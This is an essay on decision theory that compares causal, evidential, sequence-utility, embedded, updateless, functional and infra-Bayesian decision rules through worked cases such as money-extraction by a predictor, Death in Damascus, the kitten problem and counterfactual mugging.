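The objection in Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) requires only a single choice. A seller offers two boxes for \$1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put \$3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer knows this.

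Whichever box the buyer chooses, it contains money only if the seller was wrong. A purchase is therefore worth

$$0.25\times3-1=-0.25$$

dollars on average, and an evidential agent buys nothing. A causal agent instead uses its probabilities from before the choice. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be its probabilities that the seller predicted the purchase of box 1 or box 2, and $p_0$ its probability that she predicted no purchase. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted the purchase of box 1, and similarly for box 2, so

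$$P(\text{money in box 1})+P(\text{money in box 2})=(p_0+p_2)+(p_0+p_1)=1+p_0\geq1$$

At least one box therefore has a probability of at least 1/2 of containing money. Buying that box has a causal value of at least $0.5\times3-1=0.50$ dollars, so the agent buys it. As soon as it has paid, it agrees with the seller that the purchase was bad.

The seller doesn't need to be nearly this accurate. If she is right 51% of the time, she can put \$2.02 in the boxes instead of \$3. The causal agent then expects to gain at least a cent, but on average it loses about a cent. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a program that played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people online and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program, anyone who has its source code can predict it perfectly.

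A further offer turns the average loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for \$0.20. The causal agent knows that it will buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday it treats that purchase like any other future event, so it expects the purchase to lose \$0.25. It pays the \$0.20, although it could refuse both offers and lose nothing. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent pays to commit itself only before the prediction, while it can still affect what is in the box. Here the prediction comes before both decisions, so the agent has no more control over the boxes' contents on Monday than on Tuesday.

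Spencer describes a similar case in which the comparison with prisoners fails. The agent can enter Room 1 and get \$35, or enter Room 2, which contains an envelope with \$40 and two boxes with \$100 between them. If a reliable predictor expected the agent to take one of the boxes, it put the whole \$100 in the other. If it expected the agent to take the envelope, it put \$50 in each box. The causal values of the two boxes add up to \$100, so at least one box is worth \$50 or more, which is more than the envelope. A causal agent foresees that it would take a box and probably find it empty, so it chooses Room 1. Yet if it thinks the boxes are equally likely to contain the money, its earlier and later selves both value every plan in Room 2 above \$35, so a conflict of aims between them can't explain the choice. Spencer concludes that preferring Room 1 is a sensible precaution for such an agent,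 and that its mistake is being disposed to take a box.

A buyer with an unpredictable coin could choose a box at random and make money on average. But under CDT, tossing the coin is never strictly better than buying the box more likely to contain money, and a seller who can see the toss can empty both boxes in response. The reply I find most promising is to give up the assumption that the buyer has a single probability for each prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a buyer with several probability distributions, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is. If the buyer judges each purchase by the least favourable distribution, it buys nothing, and it still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But it then refuses two bets even though it is certain that at least one would win, which some theorists consider irrational.

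The single sale also makes an agent with sequence utility lose money on average. If every world program fills the boxes before reading the agent's action, the weights on the programs serve as $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the agent buys a box. It doesn't pay the fee on Monday, because it assigns a value of at least \$0.50 to the policy of refusing Monday's offer and then buying. SCDT also refuses if the buyer opens the box at once, because its formula treats Tuesday's purchase as an intervention even when the agent is choosing on Monday. Both agents then lose \$0.25 on average, whereas the causal agent loses only \$0.20. In Spencer's case, the agent with sequence utility enters Room 2, takes a box and usually finds nothing, while the causal agent collects \$35.

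Oesterheld and Conitzer reach a matching result for a version of CDT that follows the policy it would have committed to on Monday. This version refuses the fee but still loses money in the single sale.

Repetition can help an agent that learns. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a causal agent that keeps playing an unwinnable game against a predictor because its causal model tells it each time that the next round is worth playing. An agent with sequence utility also considers programs in which the box it buys is empty 75% of the time because it buys it. If these responsive programs have weight $w$ and the others make a full box as likely as an empty one, a purchase is worth

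$$-0.25\,w+0.50\,(1-w)$$

dollars, which is negative once $w$ exceeds 2/3. By my calculation, each purchase shifts the evidence towards the responsive programs by about 0.19 bits on average. If they start 30 bits behind, an agent that judges each sale separately stops buying after about 165 purchases, having lost about \$41. As with Newcomb's problem, this assumes that no short program can predict the agent's choices.

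### Choices that look worse once made

In *Death in Damascus*, a case Gibbard and Harper brought into decision theory, a man in Damascus knows Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death's appointment book already names the city where Death expects to find him, and the book is very reliable. Suppose survival is worth 1 and death 0.

| | Book says Damascus | Book says Aleppo |
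|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 1 | 0 |

If $d$ is the man's probability that the book says Damascus, CDT values staying at $1-d$ and fleeing at $d$. If the book is right 90% of the time, $d$ rises to 0.9 as he becomes sure that he will stay, so fleeing looks better. As he becomes sure that he will flee, $d$ falls to 0.1, so staying looks better. Two-boxing doesn't have this problem, because an agent that leans towards it becomes more pessimistic about the opaque box but still expects to get \$1,000 more by taking both.

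Andy Egan's psychopath button, published in 2007, has a similar structure, but most people think one of the choices is clearly wrong. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, and he is fairly sure that he isn't one, but he also believes that hardly anyone except a psychopath would press it. With numbers chosen for illustration, the payoffs are:

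| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −100 | 10 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 |

If Paul thinks there is a 5% chance that he is a psychopath, the expected utility of pressing under CDT is $0.05\times(-100)+0.95\times10=4.5$, so CDT recommends pressing. Suppose the probability would be 90% if he knew he was going to press, and 3% if he knew he wasn't. If he decides to press, pressing is then worth −89, which gives him a strong reason not to. If he decides against it, pressing is worth 6.7, which gives him a reason to press after all. EDT recommends not pressing, because −89 is less than 0, the value of not pressing.

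One remedy is to treat deliberation as a process. The agent calculates causal values from its current beliefs, leans a little towards the better option, updates its beliefs about the hidden state in light of that inclination, and calculates again. It reaches an equilibrium when its inclinations stop changing. The man in Damascus reaches one when he is equally inclined to stay and to flee. If the journey reduces his utility by 0.1, the equilibrium moves to $d=0.55$, and he ends up about 56% likely to stay. Paul reaches one when he assigns probability 1/11 to being a psychopath, which corresponds to about a 7% chance that he will press. Pressing and not pressing are then both worth 0. Paul no longer rushes to press, but he still might press, and if he does he will probably die.

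Another remedy is to require that a choice be ratifiable, meaning that CDT still ranks it highest when the agent knows it will make that choice. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. In *Death in Damascus* and the psychopath case, neither option is. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that no option is ratifiable in their case either. A buyer who knows it will buy box 1 should prefer box 2, and a buyer who knows it will buy nothing should think both boxes probably contain money.

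Schwarz accepts this consequence in the comments on *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*. He says that if no option is ratifiable, the rational response is to remain undecided. Something below the level of conscious choice may then determine what the agent does, but the agent hasn't rationally chosen it. This position is consistent, but it offers little guidance to someone who must be in one of the two cities by tomorrow.

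A reader of Schwarz's post describes a case in which such indecision leads to a sure loss. The agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then keep it or pay \$60 to exchange it for the next in the cycle. A perfect predictor has left empty the box the agent will end up with, put \$100 in the next one, and put a bill charging the agent \$100 in the remaining one. Suppose the agent has picked A and expects to keep it with probability $x$. Keeping A is worth $100x-100$ dollars and exchanging it is worth $100x-60$, so a causal agent exchanges it whatever $x$ is, and pays \$60 for an empty box. The agent would have lost nothing by keeping A, because the predictor would have foreseen that too and left A empty. Schwarz finds the case worrying, but says the answer may depend on whether the predictor can foresee how the agent's indecision ends.

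### An agent without beliefs about its next action

This kind of instability arises only if a belief changes as the agent leans towards an act. The expected utility formula for sequence utility has no such belief, because the weights on its programs don't depend on the next action. If the programs that name Damascus have 40% of the weight, staying is worth 0.6 and fleeing 0.4 however long the agent deliberates, so it stays. If the weights are equal, the agent is indifferent and can use any rule to break the tie.

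The same holds in the three-box case. Picking B directly gives the agent the same box as picking A and exchanging it, but saves \$60, so the agent never pays for an exchange. The predictor foresees which box the agent will keep, so that box is empty and the agent breaks even. Here the agent avoids a loss that a causal agent suffers, because it ignores evidence from its own actions.

Sequence utility leads to the worst outcome in the psychopath case. If a program in which the agent is a psychopath has 5% of the weight, and programs in which it isn't have the rest, pressing is worth 4.5 and the agent presses. A causal agent that deliberated would become suspicious of its own willingness to press, but nothing prompts that suspicion in the agent with sequence utility. If pressing is as strong a sign of psychopathy as Egan's story assumes, the average result is −89.

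Instability can return in a weaker form when the choice repeats. Suppose the man faces a fine each day instead of death. If he stays in Damascus and is fined, programs that name Damascus on most days gain weight, and he may flee the next day. If he is fined again there, he may move back. Each day's calculation has a definite answer, but he can keep shifting between the cities, much as the reinforcement learners of Bell and colleagues drifted between rock, paper and scissors.

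What he learns can also change how much he would pay to let a coin decide. In *Dicing with Death*, Ahmed adds the option of paying for a random device to choose the city. If Death can't foresee the result, the device gives a survival chance of one half, but a causal agent won't pay anything for it, because the chance already seems to be at least that high in one of the cities. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* defends CDT by questioning both Death's predictive powers and the device's role in the story. In the repeated version with fines, suppose that weight $w$ goes to programs in which the predictor catches the man 90% of the time wherever he chooses to go, and the rest goes to programs in which both cities are equally safe. His chance of escaping the fine is then $0.5-0.4w$ if he chooses a city himself and 0.5 if he uses the coin. As he gains evidence for the first kind of program, he becomes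 willing to pay for the coin.

### The condition these objections share

Each objection requires a correlation between action and hidden state, as in Newcomb's problem, and a method of evaluating actions that ignores this correlation. *Dutch-Booking CDT*, a post that its author has since replaced with an improved argument, proposes a similar condition. It argues that if a causal agent's causal expectations differ from its expectations conditional on the action, someone can sell the agent a set of bets that is certain to lose money. In Satan's Apple, a series of individually sensible choices also ruins the agent, but this happens because the utility function is discontinuous and requires no hidden state.

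The correlation can be perfect even without a predictor. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* discusses one of Ahmed's cases, in which an agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything it does. The agent bets that the past and the laws determine that it will not raise its arm.

| | They determine that it won't | They don't |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | \$10 | −\$1 |
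| Don't raise it | \$1 | −\$10 |

Raising the arm pays \$9 more in each column, and the agent can't influence the past, so CDT, as usually interpreted, recommends raising it. But the agent is certain to lose \$1 if it raises its arm and certain to win \$1 if it doesn't. Kment proposes that agents should use EDT to the extent that they think facts beyond their influence determine their choice, and CDT otherwise. A world program that receives the action from outside can't represent a past that determines the action. At most, it can store the answer to the bet as a separate fact, and an agent with sequence utility then raises its arm and loses \$1.

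Giving up causal decision theory may not be enough to restore consistency over time. Critics have recently charged both causal and evidential decision theory with inconsistency. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, under the assumptions about belief behind those charges, every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces similar trouble.

How an agent with sequence utility handles the correlation depends on where the correlation is. If it exists in the world but in none of the agent's programs, the agent loses money without any conflict between its plans and its later choices. If a responsive program contains it, the agent treats it as an effect of its action and takes it into account. A program could instead run a copy of the agent to decide what to put in the seller's boxes. This program keeps the correlation, but the formula changes only the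 action fed into the program, not the copy's choice. If such a program had nearly all the weight and its seller never made a mistake, the agent would buy the box its copy didn't buy. An exact copy would have bought the same box as the agent, so the program's copy can't be exact.

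## Can the utility function be kept and the evaluation of alternatives changed?

So far the weights on world programs have stayed the same whatever the agent considers doing, but the utility function $U$ doesn't require this. If the agent has beliefs about how it tends to act in each world, it can use the probability of each program given its policy instead:

$$EU_{\text{evid}}(\pi)=\sum_{q}P(q\mid\pi)\;U\big(q,a^{\pi q}\big)$$

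In the kitten problem, causal and evidential agents can have the same utility function and still choose differently. The causal agent pets the kitten, while the evidential agent abstains and gets one unit of utility less than it would have by petting, whether or not it has the parasite.

### Conditioning on the next action or on the whole policy

With several steps, an evidential agent also has to decide how much of its own future to condition on. SAEDT conditions on the next action only, and SPEDT on the next action and everything the policy will do afterwards. The value of a policy is recursive in both cases:

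$$\begin{aligned}\text{SAEDT:}\quad V^{\pi}(h_ta_t)&=\sum_{e_t}\mu(e_t\mid h_ta_t)\big(u(e_t)+V^{\pi}(h_ta_te_t)\big)\\\text{SPEDT:}\quad V^{\pi}(h_ta_t)&=\sum_{e_t}\mu(e_t\mid h_ta_t,\pi_{t+1:m})\big(u(e_t)+V^{\pi}(h_ta_te_t)\big)\end{aligned}$$

Here $\pi_{t+1:m}$ is the event that the agent takes the actions $\pi$ prescribes from step $t+1$ until its lifetime ends at step $m$. If the agent takes only one action, there are no later actions to condition on, so the two theories agree.

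Everitt and colleagues separate them with a longer version of the kitten problem. Half of all agents have the parasite. The agent can first see a doctor, which reduces its utility by 4 and removes any parasite. If it skips the doctor, a healthy agent always meets a kitten, while an infected one meets a kitten with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls ill. As before, infected agents pet the kitten 80% of the time and healthy agents 20% of the time. Everitt and colleagues calculate the evidential values of the first two plans below. The other entries come from applying their formulas to the same numbers.

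| Plan | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the doctor | **−4** | −4 | **−4** |
| No doctor, don't pet | −4.29 | **−3.55** | −5 |
| No doctor, pet | −6.07 | −6.89 | −4.4 |

A SPEDT agent reasons that it would not pet a kitten if it met one, and that agents like that are usually healthy. This plan alone lowers the probability it assigns to being infected from 50% to 11/31, or about 35%, before any kitten has appeared, so the doctor no longer seems worth the fee. A SAEDT agent counts not petting a kitten as evidence only once it faces one, so it sees the doctor. An evidential theorist can say that agents with the SPEDT plan are healthier on average if the model is accurate, but the plan doesn't make them healthier. If an agent with a 50% chance of infection adopts the plan, it gets −5 on average, when it could have had −4.

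An SAEDT agent makes a smaller version of the same mistake. It would pay the doctor up to 4.29, whereas an SCDT agent would pay up to 4.4 and an SPEDT agent only 3.55. At a fee of 4.35, both evidential agents stay away from the doctor and average −5, while the SCDT agent pays and gets −4.35.

SPEDT seems open to a worse abuse, in which an agent that dislikes rain plans to do something wildly out of character whenever it rains. Rain followed by that behaviour is very improbable, so adopting the plan would be evidence of dry weather. Everitt and colleagues reply that SPEDT only recommends plans the agent would carry out, and that once it is raining the agent would have no reason to follow this one. But the example still shows that SPEDT treats future actions as evidence about earlier chance events, so it can disagree with SAEDT and SCDT even in a model with only one hidden state.

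The lifetime $m$ has to be finite because an agent that is never quite certain of its next action typically gives probability 0 to following any particular policy for ever. Taking longer and longer lifetimes doesn't always solve this. Suppose infected agents pet a kitten with probability 0.9 on odd days and 0.1 on even days, and healthy agents do the reverse. With even prior odds, the plan to pet a kitten every day makes infection 90% probable if the agent lives for an odd number of days and 50% probable if it lives for an even number, so the probability doesn't converge as the lifetime grows. Continuity of $U$ doesn't help, because the problem is in the agent's belief about its present condition, not in the value of distant days. SPEDT therefore can't simply take over a utility function on infinite sequences, whereas SAEDT can because it conditions on one action at a time.

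### Embedded best responses

Despite the kitten, recent work on embedded agents has adopted action-evidential choice. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, each hypothesis is a "universe" that generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts, as in joint AIXI. The weighted mixture of universes, $\rho$, splits into a self-model, $\rho(a_t\mid h_t)$, and an environment model, $\rho(e_t\mid h_ta_t)$. To evaluate a policy, the agent puts it in place of the self-model and keeps the environment model:

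$$\rho^{\pi}(a_1e_1\dots a_te_t)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\pi(a_i\mid h_i)\,\rho(e_i\mid h_ia_i)$$

An embedded best response is a policy with the highest expected discounted reward under $\rho^{\pi}$ after every history. This is SAEDT with a learned model. It requires $\rho$ to give every action positive probability after every history. Including one universe of uniformly random symbols in the mixture ensures this.

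The alternative was to intervene on actions, so that only percepts change the weights of the universes. The paper gives two reasons for conditioning instead. Conditioning opens new routes to cooperation, and it fits current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions. The second reason is about convenience, and the first will persuade only those who already think it rational to cooperate because a similar agent would. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* takes the opposite view and builds its universal model around an explicit distinction between intervention and evidence. It holds that without this distinction, an agent can't use what others do to infer what would happen if it did the same.

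The case for cooperation rests on a prisoners' dilemma against an exact copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose each universe fixes both players' moves in advance. The agent gives weight $w$ to universes where the moves match because the players are copies, split evenly between cooperation and defection, and spreads the rest evenly over all four combinations. Its own cooperation rules out every universe in which it defects, so the other player then cooperates with probability $(1+w)/2$. The values are

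$$V(\text{cooperate})=1+w,\qquad V(\text{defect})=2-w$$

and the agent cooperates if $w$ is more than one half. With weights that ignore its own action, the other player cooperates with probability 1/2 either way and defecting is better by 1.

The paper measures this kind of link between a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ by comparing the weight of their combination with the product of their separate weights:

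$$S=\log\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

In the example, $S$ is $\log_2(1+w)$ bits for a universe where the moves match, so the agent cooperates only if $S$ exceeds about 0.58 bits there. If $S$ is 0 everywhere, the embedded agent behaves exactly like a dualistic one. With weights that favour short programs, the average of $S$ is always positive, because one program used twice takes fewer bits to describe than two different programs. But this average may be too small to change what the agent does.

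If an agent's hypotheses include the universe it is in, its predictions along the actual history converge to the truth. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that such agents, playing a repeated game, approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium". Each agent's policy is then approximately a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with the other agents' choices. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) shows that Bayesian players of a known repeated game approach an ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

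An embedded equilibrium can include cooperation between copies in a single round, which a Nash equilibrium can't. But it doesn't guarantee cooperation, because if each player believes the other will defect whatever happens, both defect and both see what they expected.

An embedded agent also wins the bet about determinism that costs an agent with sequence utility a dollar, because it treats keeping its arm down as evidence that the past determined that it would. The same reasoning makes it leave the kitten alone if, in the universes it considers, petting is correlated with having the parasite.

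### Planning only one step ahead

An embedded best response still assumes that the agent will control all its future actions. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, drops this assumption. His agent chooses its next action and merely predicts the rest of its behaviour:

$$a_t\in\arg\max_{a}\;E_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i r_i\;\Big|\;h_ta\Big]$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, $\gamma_i$ is its discount factor, and $\xi$ is now a mixture over whole histories. Wyeth calls this rule action-evidential decision theory, or AEDT. AEDT can also use a sequence utility. If every universe $\lambda$ is deterministic and contains the action sequence $a^{\lambda}$, the value of action $a$ is $\sum_{\lambda}P(\lambda\mid h_ta)\,U(\lambda,a^{\lambda})$. The second argument of $U$ is then redundant, because $\lambda$ already determines the agent's actions.

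The programs in Wyeth's mixture have access to a reflective oracle, so the agent's own policy is among its hypotheses. This removes the failure that Wyeth and Hutter found in joint AIXI. Every finite history has positive probability, as in joint AIXI, but Wyeth does not settle what happens when learning brings an action's probability very close to 0, for instance after the agent has read its own source code.

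The oracle also makes dualistic and embedded beliefs more similar. An agent could keep separate mixtures for its environment and its policy. Wyeth shows that the combined probabilities then equal those of the joint mixture up to a constant factor, because each mixture contains the other as a hypothesis. He concludes that the choice between them is only an initial bias, which experience can override in either direction. But until the agent has that experience, a constant factor can reverse its decision.

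Predicting one's own behaviour is useful when something may interfere with it. Wyeth considers a robot that cleans a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. Suppose cleaning a room is worth 10, misbehaving is worth −20, and the robot misbehaves on 60% of its visits to these rooms. AIXI plans its future actions and expects to behave properly each time, so it values a visit at 10 and keeps going back. An agent that predicts its actions from experience values a visit at $0.4\times10-0.6\times20=-8$ and stays out.

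The drawback is that an agent may not trust itself when it should. In an example Wyeth credits to a researcher known as Diffractor, an agent wants to reach another island and swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. If arriving is worth 1, staying put 0 and drowning −10, a one-step agent jumps in only if it is more than 91% sure that it will swim. If it starts out less sure, it stays on the shore and never learns whether it would have swum. An agent that plans its later actions would plan to swim.

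Wyeth proposed a theorem that an agent with enough confidence in its own future choices is nearly optimal. He has since marked it as broken because the proof overlooks that the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't take. He also doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove a related result for an agent called AIQI, which has no model of its environment. AIQI predicts the total reward that will follow each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small fixed probability it acts at random. To learn these predictions, it inserts into its history, at regular intervals, the total reward that followed. If its hypotheses include the true distribution of its own returns, its value eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best still available. Kim and Lee also use their method to prove this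 kind of optimality for Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that predicts its own actions, without the strong assumptions of the original proof.

Random exploration eventually gets the agent into the water. But the theorem compares the agent only with the best policy from its present position onwards, so an agent that has drowned by accident also satisfies it. The result also does not favour evidential over causal choice, because in Kim and Lee's environments a percept depends only on the history and the latest action. No hidden state links the action and the percept, so conditioning on an action gives the same value as intervening on it.

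### Choosing before observing

All the rules so far use what the agent has observed to decide which worlds still matter. Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009, is a case where this seems to cost money. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for \$100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent \$10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the \$100 after tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks for the money.

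| Policy | Value before the toss | Value after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $0.5\times10{,}000-0.5\times100=4{,}950$ | −100 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay, the evidential agent because after tails nothing it does is evidence that it will be paid. SPEDT ranks paying above refusing when it evaluates policies before the toss, but it excludes that plan because the agent wouldn't carry it out.

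Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent pays. It chooses the policy that is best by its initial probabilities and follows it, whatever it observes. An agent with sequence utility does not pay, even though the formula for $EU(\pi)$ also ranks whole policies by initial weights. When the coin lands heads, the agent is never asked for money, so the program receives the same action sequence whether or not the agent would have paid after tails. Paying therefore has a cost in the tails programs and no benefit in any program.

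To get the updateless answer, we have to let a program depend on the policy itself. Let $q$ be a program with a gap wherever the world contains a copy or prediction of the agent, and let $q[\pi]$ be the ordinary program that results from putting $\pi$ in the gap. Then

$$EU_{\text{updateless}}(\pi)=\sum_{q}w(q)\;U\big(q[\pi],\,a^{\pi q[\pi]}\big)$$

The utility function is unchanged, but the agent now chooses which world each program becomes as well as the actions in it. If the agent's policy is to pay, the gap in the heads program becomes a payment of \$10,000.

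One drawback is that the agent gives up money for the sake of a world it knows is not real. It hands over the \$100 whenever its initial probability of heads was more than 1/101, however certain it now is of tails. A defender would say that paying follows from a policy that was worth having, and a critic would say that the agent no longer has any use for that policy. Another drawback is that somebody has to specify where the gaps are. Everitt and colleagues noted that updateless decision theory had not yet been explicitly formalised. Ten years after their paper first appeared, Wyeth was still dissatisfied with the available versions. He says the best of them outperform every fast heuristic but take exponential time.

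### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, makes the gap part of the causal diagram. An agent's choice is the output of some function $F$ applied to its situation $h$. A copy of the agent computes the same function, and so may a good predictor. FDT intervenes on the output of the function instead of on one physical action:

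$$\arg\max_{a}\;E\big[U\mid do(F(h)=a)\big]$$

An FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem because changing the output of $F$ also changes the prediction. It cooperates with its copy for the same reason. In the kitten problem it pets the kitten, because the output of $F$ has no effect on whether it has the parasite. FDT therefore avoids the evidential agent's loss in the kitten problem and the causal agent's loss in Newcomb's problem. By Everitt and colleagues' standard of getting the most utility, FDT is better than both evidential and causal decision theory.

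The difficulty is that the value of $F(h)$ is a mathematical fact. If $F$ returns "one box", then its returning "both" is as impossible as $7\times8$ having a different value. Pearl's calculus can be used to work out what follows from an intervention once a diagram exists, but not which other facts should change along with a mathematical one. Ordinary logic doesn't help, since a false supposition of this kind implies everything, which is how the agent in the five-and-ten problem came to reject the ten dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares draw their diagrams by hand and admit that they have no general method for constructing them.

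The diagram seems obvious in easy cases, but it is less clear for a predictor that forecasts from a brain scan with 99% accuracy. The predictor may have simulated the agent's reasoning, in which case its forecast belongs downstream of $F$. Or it may have found a pattern in the blood vessels that correlates with taking one box, in which case FDT treats the forecast like the parasite and recommends taking both. The payoffs and probabilities are the same in both cases, so FDT's advice depends on a fact about the predictor's method that the agent may be unable to discover. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* leaves FDT and SPEDT aside partly because they are hard to formalise for an agent that acts repeatedly.

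In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that FDT's advice is bad even where it is clear. He imagines a man who is deciding whether to have children and knows that they would make him miserable. The man's father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends that he have children.

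Suppose, for illustration, that a childless life is worth 100, a miserable life with children 10, and non-existence 0. If $c$ is the probability that the father used the same function, FDT values having children at 10 and remaining childless at $100(1-c)$, so it recommends having children whenever $c$ is above 0.9. But the son is already alive and his decision can't change that, so remaining childless would give him 100.

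The defence is the same as for paying in counterfactual mugging. Sons who follow the other rule mostly never exist, so they don't get the benefit of being childless. This is a good reason for an ancestor to want his descendants to follow FDT, but I don't think it gives the son a reason, because he knows which case he is in. The difference between choosing a rule for others and choosing an act for oneself also divided the two sides over Newcomb's problem, and FDT doesn't remove it.

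### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and her collaborators developed, gets similar verdicts without supposing that a function returns something it doesn't. It handles a predictor by applying its worst-case rule across every prediction the predictor might have made. That rule alone would make the agent take both boxes, since the worst case is an empty box. The theory therefore adds a rule that if the agent ever acts against the stored prediction, the result scores higher than any real outcome.

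| Stored prediction | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box (full) | 1,000,000 | contradiction |
| Both boxes (empty) | contradiction | 1,000 |
| Worst case | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Since a contradiction is never the worst case, only correct predictions count, and the agent takes one box. The programs in the table still read only actions. However, this approach replaces the sum over programs with a minimum and changes $U$ for every combination of program and actions that involves a contradiction, so it doesn't keep the utility function entirely intact.

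The agent also pays in counterfactual mugging. If the stored prediction is "refuse", the policy of refusing is worth 0, while the policy of paying leads to a contradiction whenever the coin lands tails, so its worst case is better than 0. After tails, an ordinary Bayesian agent would ignore the heads branch and refuse. The infra-Bayesian update rule keeps a term for the utility at stake in the branches that have been ruled out, so the agent still prefers to pay, as it originally planned.

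The theorem on Newcomb-style problems is that the policy this method selects is also the best in the original problem if that problem is "pseudocausal". A problem is pseudocausal if the world treats two policies alike whenever they agree after every history that has a positive probability under the first. In other words, a predictor may respond to what the agent would do in some situation only if the agent has some chance of being in it.

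Newcomb's original problem meets this condition, and so does counterfactual mugging, because the coin lands tails half the time. The version with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor does not. Suppose the predictor fills the second box if and only if the agent would take it alone on seeing it full. An agent that would take both never sees a full box, so what it would do with one affects the world only through a situation of probability 0. The method then fails. If the stored prediction is "both", an agent that would in fact take the full box alone finds an empty box, takes both and gets \$1,000, and nothing it does contradicts the prediction. Its worst case is therefore the same as that of an agent that always takes both, although in the original problem the agent that would take one box would get \$1 million.

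The theorem holds again if the predictor has even a small error rate. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, the box is sometimes full even when the stored prediction is "both", and taking only that box produces a contradiction. The agent will take only the full box if that contradiction is given any score above \$1,001,000. With a perfect predictor, no score is high enough because the contradiction never occurs.
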